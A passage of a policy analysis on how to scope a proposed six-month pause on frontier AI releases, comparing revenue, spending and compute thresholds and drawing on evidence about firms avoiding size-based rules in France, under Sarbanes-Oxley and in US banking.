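| Number of staff | At any time | Fairly easily | Misses small expert teams, contractors and work done by AI |

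Revenue is the easiest of these criteria to defend in court, but it lags behind a company's growth. A company that sells its first model in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year does not become "large" under the state laws until January 2028. A pause from March to August 2027 would end before the company lost its exemption.

Staff numbers are the worst measure of a developer's size because a company can build a leading model with a few hundred people, and perhaps with fewer as AI does more of the research. Yearly research spending looks best for a pause because it rises before a company has a model to sell. Anthropic's framework counts either revenue or research spending as evidence of size, which avoids the most obvious gap in the state laws.

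### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most developed case for a spending test. It proposes applying frontier rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

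They begin with the weakness of rules that depend on a model's training compute. One of their examples is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce synthetic data, and whether a developer should count the same work twice when a run fails and restarts. It is harder to decide how to treat a new model trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a covered model helped to invent. Legislators could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and companies would have reason to exploit the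 differences.

They also argue that much of the danger lies in what a company does. It may guard its research secrets badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system, and a rule about one model's properties will not prevent either failure. American regulators have similarly long supervised banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

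A pause that applied to companies above a spending threshold would be easy to run. The government could publish a list of those companies, and everyone could see whether one of them had released a new model, without anyone having to measure the model first. But the pause would also stop harmless products, such as a better speech-recognition tool, unless it exempted them.

The expert group whose report California's legislators cite in SB 53 was wary of tests based only on a company's characteristics, such as its size. A company with few staff may build a leading model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A spending test avoids most of this criticism, but it could still exempt developers that reproduce dangerous abilities later at lower cost. Even if only the biggest spenders can build the next frontier model, many others may be able to match last year's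 dangerous abilities.

A company test therefore suits duties about conduct, such as security and staff supervision, better than a halt on releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out model-based requirements, which they would fit into a wider system for supervising companies. A pause could likewise combine the two by covering every company above the spending threshold, plus any other developer whose model proves more dangerous than those already on sale.

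### Hard cases

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised $3 billion and had about 20 staff. Even if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would escape the heavier duties in all three states as long as its revenue stayed low. New York's original test would probably have covered it once it spent $100 million on computing. A pause should cover such a company, since its lack of sales means only that a pause would affect fewer customers.

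The state laws add together the revenue of companies that control one another or share an owner, so a large company cannot avoid them by putting its AI team in a small subsidiary. They do not clearly cover a large investor that lacks control. For example, a company might own 40 per cent of a start-up, supply all its chips and have the right to sell its models. During a pause, the investor could launch new models through that start-up. The drafter could count the two companies together if one supplies most of the other's computing power or has exclusive rights to its models.

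New York exempts accredited universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426*). A university that sold access to its model would presumably lose the exemption for that activity. It is less clear whether publishing the weights alongside a journal article counts as research. California has no such exemption, so a university with revenue of several billion dollars, such as Stanford, could be a "large frontier developer" if it ever trained a large enough model. A release pause needs no exemption for studying models in a laboratory, since it wouldn't restrict that work, and it should treat a university that publishes a model like any other developer.

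The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include nongovernmental organisations, so charitable status does not put a developer outside the RAISE Act. But a charity that gives away its model weights may never have revenue above $500 million. Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine models in detail and small firms use them cheaply. However, it is also the least reversible kind of release, and an exemption for non-profits would favour it and tempt companies to set up charities to publish their weights.

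SB 53 applies to anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross its threshold. Read literally, it does not cover an outsider who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines have a similar gap, because they generally treat the outsider as the maker of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Under an amendment text from the Illinois General Assembly, a person who modifies a frontier model could become its developer, and the original developer would not be responsible for an unconnected person's version. A pause could take the same approach to anyone whose fine-tuning adds a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard.

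### Small firms that depend on a paused model

Most small AI companies build products on models they rent from other companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this does not make them frontier developers in New York. They would therefore need no exemption from a pause with the same scope. An exemption could not help them anyway, because the pause would apply to their suppliers.

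Under a release pause, small companies that build on frontier models can keep using the current model and only have to wait for the next one. For example, a ten-person company that sells software for checking medical bills might have promised large hospitals a version built on the next model because the current one makes too many mistakes for them. It could lose those contracts if the model is delayed by six months. A company whose product already works would hardly notice the delay, and might even gain from it, since it would not have to rebuild its software for a new model every few months.

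Developers often retire old models when new ones arrive, and the supplier could cause worse trouble by going ahead with a retirement it had scheduled before the pause. It could also raise its prices, knowing that no rival can launch anything better. A drafter could require paused developers to keep existing models available on the same terms, unless a model must be withdrawn for safety reasons.

A release pause would also let a developer use its newest model to write software that competes with its own customers. A medical-billing company, for example, would have to work with an older model while its supplier's engineers used the unreleased one. Selling that software would not breach the pause, because nobody outside the developer would have access to the model. A ban on all such products would be hard to enforce, since most of a developer's software will soon contain some AI-written code.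 The drafter could at least forbid the developer to sell a service that runs on the withheld model, since that would effectively release it.

### Do frontier rules protect incumbents?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators. There is some evidence for the broader suspicion that regulation favours large firms. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, a study of American industries, found that a 10 per cent increase in an industry's regulatory restrictions was associated with about 0.5 per cent fewer small firms and no similar change in the number of large ones. The finding is a correlation and does not concern AI, but it is what one would expect if the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small firms.

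The accusation that regulation protects incumbents doesn't fit the state laws well, because the $500 million threshold puts the heaviest costs on the incumbents. It fits a pause without exemptions better, because companies with popular models on sale would keep their customers while a challenger with a better model waited. Those companies would gain most if a rival was about to overtake them, but outsiders could not tell whether one was.

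Exempting small developers removes this advantage but puts the leading companies at a disadvantage. Exempt companies could sell newer models while the leaders could not release theirs, so the leaders would have less reason to support the pause or to obey it willingly. If a start-up's model then helped somebody attack a hospital, the public would have gone without the leaders' new models and still not been protected from the attack.

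Both sides have a point, and a limit on what exempt developers may release would address much of both concerns. A small developer could release a model during the pause if the model was no more dangerous than those already on sale when the pause began. The developer could catch up with the incumbents' products and compete on price but, like the incumbents, would have to wait to release a much more capable model.

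The comparison has to include safeguards, because a model that matches Fable 5 at hacking but answers every request is more dangerous than Fable 5. Models with downloadable weights should be compared only with each other, because users can strip out their safeguards. Somebody would also have to test each model, which brings back a fixed cost that small developers can least afford. The government could pay for the tests of companies below the size line, which would reduce their burden and keep the standard the same. But a company with $3 billion in the bank should pay for its own tests, even if it has nothing to sell.

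## Cliff effects at the threshold and how to soften them

If a pause exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, a company that earned $499 million can keep releasing models while one that earned $501 million has to wait. That gives companies near the line a reason to stay under it, or appear to. How many would do so depends on how sharply the restrictions increase at the line and how easily a company can avoid them.

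### Notches, kinks and the sizes a company would avoid

Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes a company's total burden jump, and a kink if crossing it changes only the rate on further growth. Income tax brackets are usually kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. A pause that exempts small developers creates a notch, because a company that crosses the threshold has to hold back all its new models.

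Suppose every company with revenue above a threshold T must pay a fixed cost K each year, and profit is a share m of revenue. A company that stops at the threshold earns mT, while one with a larger revenue R earns mR − K. Growing past T raises profit only if mR − K is greater than mT, which means R must exceed T + K/m. A company would therefore avoid any revenue between T and T + K/m if it could.

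Suppose the threshold is $500 million in revenue, the profit margin is 20 per cent and crossing the threshold adds a fixed cost of $20 million. A company with revenue of $550 million would earn $90 million after the fixed cost, but it could have earned $100 million by keeping its revenue at $500 million. Any company with revenue between $500 million and $600 million would likewise earn more by staying at the threshold.

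A pause costs a company sales rather than a fee, so its cost is better expressed as a share c of the year's profit. Growing pays only if mR(1 − c) is greater than mT, so the range ends at T ÷ (1 − c). If the pause costs a quarter of the year's profit, the range ends at about $667 million. An exempt company may also win customers from paused rivals. If that raised its profit by 10 per cent, the range would reach about $733 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

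If the pause instead took a quarter of only the profit from revenue above $500 million, the threshold would be a kink. A company would always earn more by growing, though a quarter less on each sale above the threshold. Some companies might still stop at the threshold because the extra sales were no longer worth the effort, but companies would have no range of sizes to avoid.

The calculation covers a single year. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass from $500 million to $667 million in about five months, and stopping its growth to avoid one pause would cost it far more than the pause itself. The incentive to stay under the threshold is therefore strongest for companies that are growing slowly or can get under it without giving up real business.

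### French companies with 49 workers

French companies with 50 or more workers have long had to set up a works council and share profits with their staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these rules from the sizes of companies in tax records from 1995 to 2007. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of companies normally falls in a straight line as size increases. The French data showed a bulge just below 50 workers and a dip above it, and the straight line resumed at a lower level from about 59 workers.

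The bulge comes from companies that stay small to avoid the rules, and the width of the dip indicates which sizes they avoid. The lower line suggests that companies above the threshold hire fewer people than they otherwise would. From these features, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The total cost jumps by only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage at the fiftieth worker, then rises with each further hire. By their figures, the French rule is therefore a small notch followed by a kink.

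Even a small notch can empty a wide range of company sizes above the threshold, because a company's last few workers usually bring in little more than they cost. The simple formula misses this because it assumes that every sale is equally profitable. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) divides the cost differently, into a payment the first time a company reaches 50 workers and a continuing payroll tax. A one-off payment matters less to a company that expects to stay large.

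Garicano and colleagues estimate the overall loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. These are large figures for one threshold, and they depend on the assumption that companies obey the rules once they have 50 workers.

### Real shrinkage and false figures

Much of the French bulge seems to come from companies under-reporting their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each company's size from social security payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 workers disappeared. The share of companies that under-reported rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold, and these companies often left out exactly enough workers to declare 49.

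Companies also escaped the rules by understating their size. The share with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when their declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when their true size passed it. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains why this was easy. The legal headcount depended on details of employment contracts that unions outside the company could not see, so people relied on the number in the company's public accounts. In practice, nobody punished a company for getting that number wrong. Companies that understated their size went on to grow about as fast as the others.

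Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, citing the penalties for lying to the authorities and a rise in investment per worker just below the threshold, which suggested that companies were replacing workers with machines. But understating headcount would also raise reported investment per worker. Their better defence is that they got similar estimates from payroll data, because most of the estimated cost comes from the lower line above the threshold, not from the spike.

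A later official evaluation suggests that a few companies do stay smaller. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, counted 1,213 companies with 49 workers and only 537 with 50 in the tax returns for 2018. Payroll data showed no such drop, but did show slightly more companies with 30 to 50 workers than a straight line would predict, and slightly slower growth among them. Managers may start to limit growth long before they reach the threshold, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

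Companies seem to have rarely split up to stay below the threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that they created subsidiaries for this purpose, and Garicano and colleagues found the same break among companies that belonged to no group. But earlier research cited by Mikayelyan and colleagues found that industrial companies used subcontractors to avoid the thresholds between 1984 and 2003. Subcontractors are easier to arrange than subsidiaries, and their workers never appear on the company's payroll.

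### American companies under $75 million

American companies had to be more inventive because their threshold depended on a public share price. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that these audits have a large fixed cost. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, median audit fees in 2004 among the smallest companies were 1.14 per cent of revenue for those that filed Section 404 reports and 0.79 per cent for those that did not. For companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13 and 0.07 per cent.

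The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly let companies postpone these audits if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008 draft, published 2009) compared these exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply. Using 6,946 yearly observations, it measured how much the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the Act.

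The exemption made companies about 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. Exempt companies nearer the threshold, with a float of at least $45 million, cut investment by 3.3 per cent of their assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They also became more likely to pay cash out to shareholders, which lowers the share price.

Other companies seem to have managed the timing of their news. Officials checked a company's float on one day a year, the last business day of its second financial quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies published a larger share of bad news and were less likely to report higher earnings, and their earnings recovered more than usual the next quarter. The result on bad news comes from only 175 observations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders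 from a wasteful rule or themselves from scrutiny.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the same threshold to measure the audits' effects. The audits led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but they also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Managers who stayed under the threshold were therefore probably avoiding a real expense.

The avoidance did not last. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (2016) describes a study of nearly 161,000 public float figures from 1993 to 2015. It found modest bunching below $75 million after the Act, mostly between 2003 and 2009, and almost none after that. The decline may be partly because auditors adopted a less demanding standard in 2007. But a rule that causes little bunching may still be expensive to comply with, because companies may find it costly to hold their size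 down.

### Banks and the $10 billion line

American banks face a cliff effect at $10 billion in assets. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve capped the fee that larger banks collect from shops when a customer pays by debit card. Their average fee fell from about 44 to 24 cents a purchase, while smaller banks kept the higher fee. A bank that crosses the threshold loses the difference on all its cards, including those it issued years ago.

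Suppose a bank just below the line collects $40 million a year in these fees and earns a profit of 1 per cent of assets. Crossing the line would cost it about $18 million a year, so by the formula K/m it would avoid every size from $10 billion to $11.8 billion. It could also jump over that range by buying another bank. A size exemption for AI developers could similarly encourage a small company to sell itself to a large one, the opposite of the exemption's purpose.

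The two main rules at the $10 billion threshold measure size differently. The fee cap depends on the combined year-end assets of a bank and its affiliates, so a bank can sell loans in December to stay exempt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes over supervision only when a bank has reported more than $10 billion in assets for four quarters in a row. A December sale can interrupt that count too, but a bank relying on such sales would have to repeat them every year.

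Counting affiliates has not stopped large businesses from using small banks. Chime, a financial technology company with millions of customers, is not a bank and issues its debit cards through two partner banks below the threshold. The partners can charge the higher fee and share it with Chime. This is legal because the exemption depends on the size of the bank, not the business behind the card.

### What AI developers would probably do

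California's revenue test for AI developers took effect only in January 2026, so companies have had little time to adapt to it. Experience in other sectors suggests which responses would be cheapest for them.

Developers are most likely to respond to a compute threshold by training just under it, because they lose so little by doing so. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that cuts a training run by a tenth loses only about five weeks of progress. A six-month pause would justify a much bigger cut, because efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ could do about as well by staying just under the threshold and releasing the smaller model at once.

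A company could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its training. Dividing one run into stages would not work under California's definition, which already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute. It is harder to prevent a company from training several specialised models, each below the threshold, and adding software that sends each question to the right one. The combined product might be nearly as capable as one large model. A drafter could add up the compute of all the models a company sells as one service, but then some ordinary products that combine several small models would also cross the threshold.

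Licensing a model through a small firm would work much as Chime's cards do. A paused developer could license its new model to an exempt start-up it does not control and take most of the revenue as a fee. This takes only a contract and a few weeks to set up, so it could be done during a six-month pause. The simplest answer is to apply the pause to the model itself, so that no company may release it, regardless of who owns the company.

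A company heading for $520 million in revenue in 2026 could stay exempt throughout 2027 by moving a little more than $20 million of business into January. It would have to start contracts later or give customers free weeks in December, because accounting rules generally count revenue when a company provides the service, not when it sends the bill. Most frontier developers earn billions, so perhaps one or two would be close enough to the threshold to try this.

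These small numbers also make avoidance hard to measure. The French bulge is visible because thousands of companies have between 40 and 60 workers. If one AI developer reports revenue of $490 million, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether it limited its revenue to stay under the threshold.

Misreporting is the easiest response to prevent in advance. French companies got away with it because no authority checked the number that decided their duties in practice. Revenue in audited accounts is much harder to misreport, and officials can check reported compute against data-centre records.

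### What each remedy costs

The usual remedies either make the jump smaller or make it harder to dodge. All of them complicate the rule.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost in clarity | Cost in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | Replaces one large jump with a slope or small steps | Each developer must work out its own duties | Officials must check exact figures for more companies |
| Multi-year average | Makes one delayed contract matter less | Low | Low, but fast-growing companies stay exempt for longer |
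| Grace period | Gives a company that has just crossed time to comply | Low | Officials must track when each company crossed |
| Counting affiliates together | Stops a company from dividing itself | The law must define control | Officials need ownership records and contracts |
| Two-part test | Catches a company that is small by only one measure | Two figures to follow, one of them open to dispute | Two sets of figures to audit |
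| Override for dangerous models | Ends the exemption where it could do most harm | High, because a developer may not know the result before testing | High, because somebody must test the models |

Grading the length of the pause by revenue can remove the notch completely. Suppose the pause rises evenly from nothing at $500 million of revenue to 180 days at $1 billion, and the full 180 days cost a quarter of a year's profit. A company just above $500 million would keep 75 cents of each extra dollar of profit, and one just below $1 billion would keep 25 cents. Companies would have no revenue range to avoid because growth would always increase their profit, although they would gain much less from it near $1 billion.

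Scaling requirements to a developer's size works much better for audits and reports than for pauses, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has less revenue. A 90-day pause for a medium-sized developer would just let it release the same model three months earlier than the full pause would.

Averages and grace periods favour companies that grow quickly, which in AI are often the ones to worry about. A developer with revenue of zero, $100 million and $1.2 billion in three successive years averages $433 million and would still be exempt. A 2019 French law went further by making many of the duties apply only after a company had been at or above a threshold for five consecutive years. Under that rule, an AI developer that crossed the line in 2027 would have no new duties until 2032. Falling below the line for one full calendar year would restart the count.

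The French change has had little visible effect so far. In tax returns, for every 100 companies with 48 or 49 workers, there were 39 with 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 in 2022. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the law made managers less anxious about declaring their companies' true size. But the ratio had started to rise before the five-year rule took effect in 2020, and the payroll data show no change in how companies grow.

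Some laws use a lower line for leaving a category than for entering it. Until the end of 2005, an American company that had crossed the $75 million line could leave only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. The lower exit line stops companies from moving in and out with every change in the share price. But a company that crosses by accident cannot easily go back, which gives companies more reason to stay well below the entry line.

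A two-part test is easier to escape if it covers only developers with both high revenue and high research spending, because a company can avoid the pause by keeping either figure low. If the test instead covers developers with high revenue *or* high research spending, the company must keep both low, which is difficult for anyone building a frontier model.

For a one-off pause, unlike a permanent law, Congress could also base exemptions on sales in a year that ended before the bill appeared. Companies can't change past sales, so the threshold would cause no bunching unless they had anticipated the pause. The exemptions would be out of date for any company that had grown rapidly since that year, and a second pause would bring bunching back because companies would expect a third.

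### Three designs and four developers

Three possible designs for the 180-day pause of 2027 show how the remedies work together:

- **Plain line:** a developer waits 180 days if its revenue in 2026 was above $500 million. Every other developer is exempt.
- **Graded line:** the wait rises evenly from nothing at $500 million to 180 days at $1 billion, using average revenue for 2024 to 2026 and counting companies under common control together.
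- **Model test:** every developer may release a model that proves no more dangerous than those on sale when the pause began, and must hold back any other for 180 days. A developer pays for the test if either its revenue or its yearly research spending is above $500 million. The government pays for the rest.

The four developers are imaginary. Alder is an established company that grows slowly. Birch is a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Cedar is growing very fast. Dogwood is a tiny firm with an exclusive licence to sell a new model from a much larger company, which does not control Dogwood.

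| Developer | Revenue in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Research spending in 2026 | New model | Plain line | Graded line | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $400m, $460m, $490m | $100m | No more dangerous than those on sale | Exempt | Exempt | Releases after a free test |
| Birch | None | $1.5bn | More dangerous | Exempt | Exempt | Waits 180 days and pays for the test |
| Cedar | $100m, $500m, $1.5bn | $900m | No more dangerous than those on sale | Waits 180 days | Waits 72 days | Releases after paying for a test |
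| Dogwood | $1m, $2m, $5m | $1m | More dangerous | Exempt | Exempt | Waits 180 days after a free test |

Both revenue thresholds delay only Cedar, though its model adds no new danger, and allow the two dangerous models to go on sale. Averaging revenue shortens Cedar's wait because its early sales were low. Counting companies under common control together does not bring Dogwood under the pause, because its supplier has a contract with it but does not control it.

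Alder's figures look the same under both revenue lines, but its incentives differ. Suppose it could have earned $560 million in 2026. It would have done better to turn away the extra business under the plain line, because $560 million is well inside the range that ends at $667 million. It could have accepted all of that business under the graded line, because its three-year average would still have been about $473 million.

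The model test leaves a much smaller notch, because crossing $500 million changes only who pays for the test. If a test costs $3 million and the profit margin is 20 per cent, the range a company would avoid is $15 million wide, compared with $167 million under the plain line. Few managers would rearrange their business for that. They would instead have a strong reason to influence the test, which would have the usual weaknesses of capability tests.

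The model test also depends on testers being ready on the first day. If they are not, Alder has to wait for a test it would pass, while under the plain line it could release its model at once. An official can apply the plain line in an afternoon from a list of company accounts, which is its main advantage for a pause that has to start quickly.
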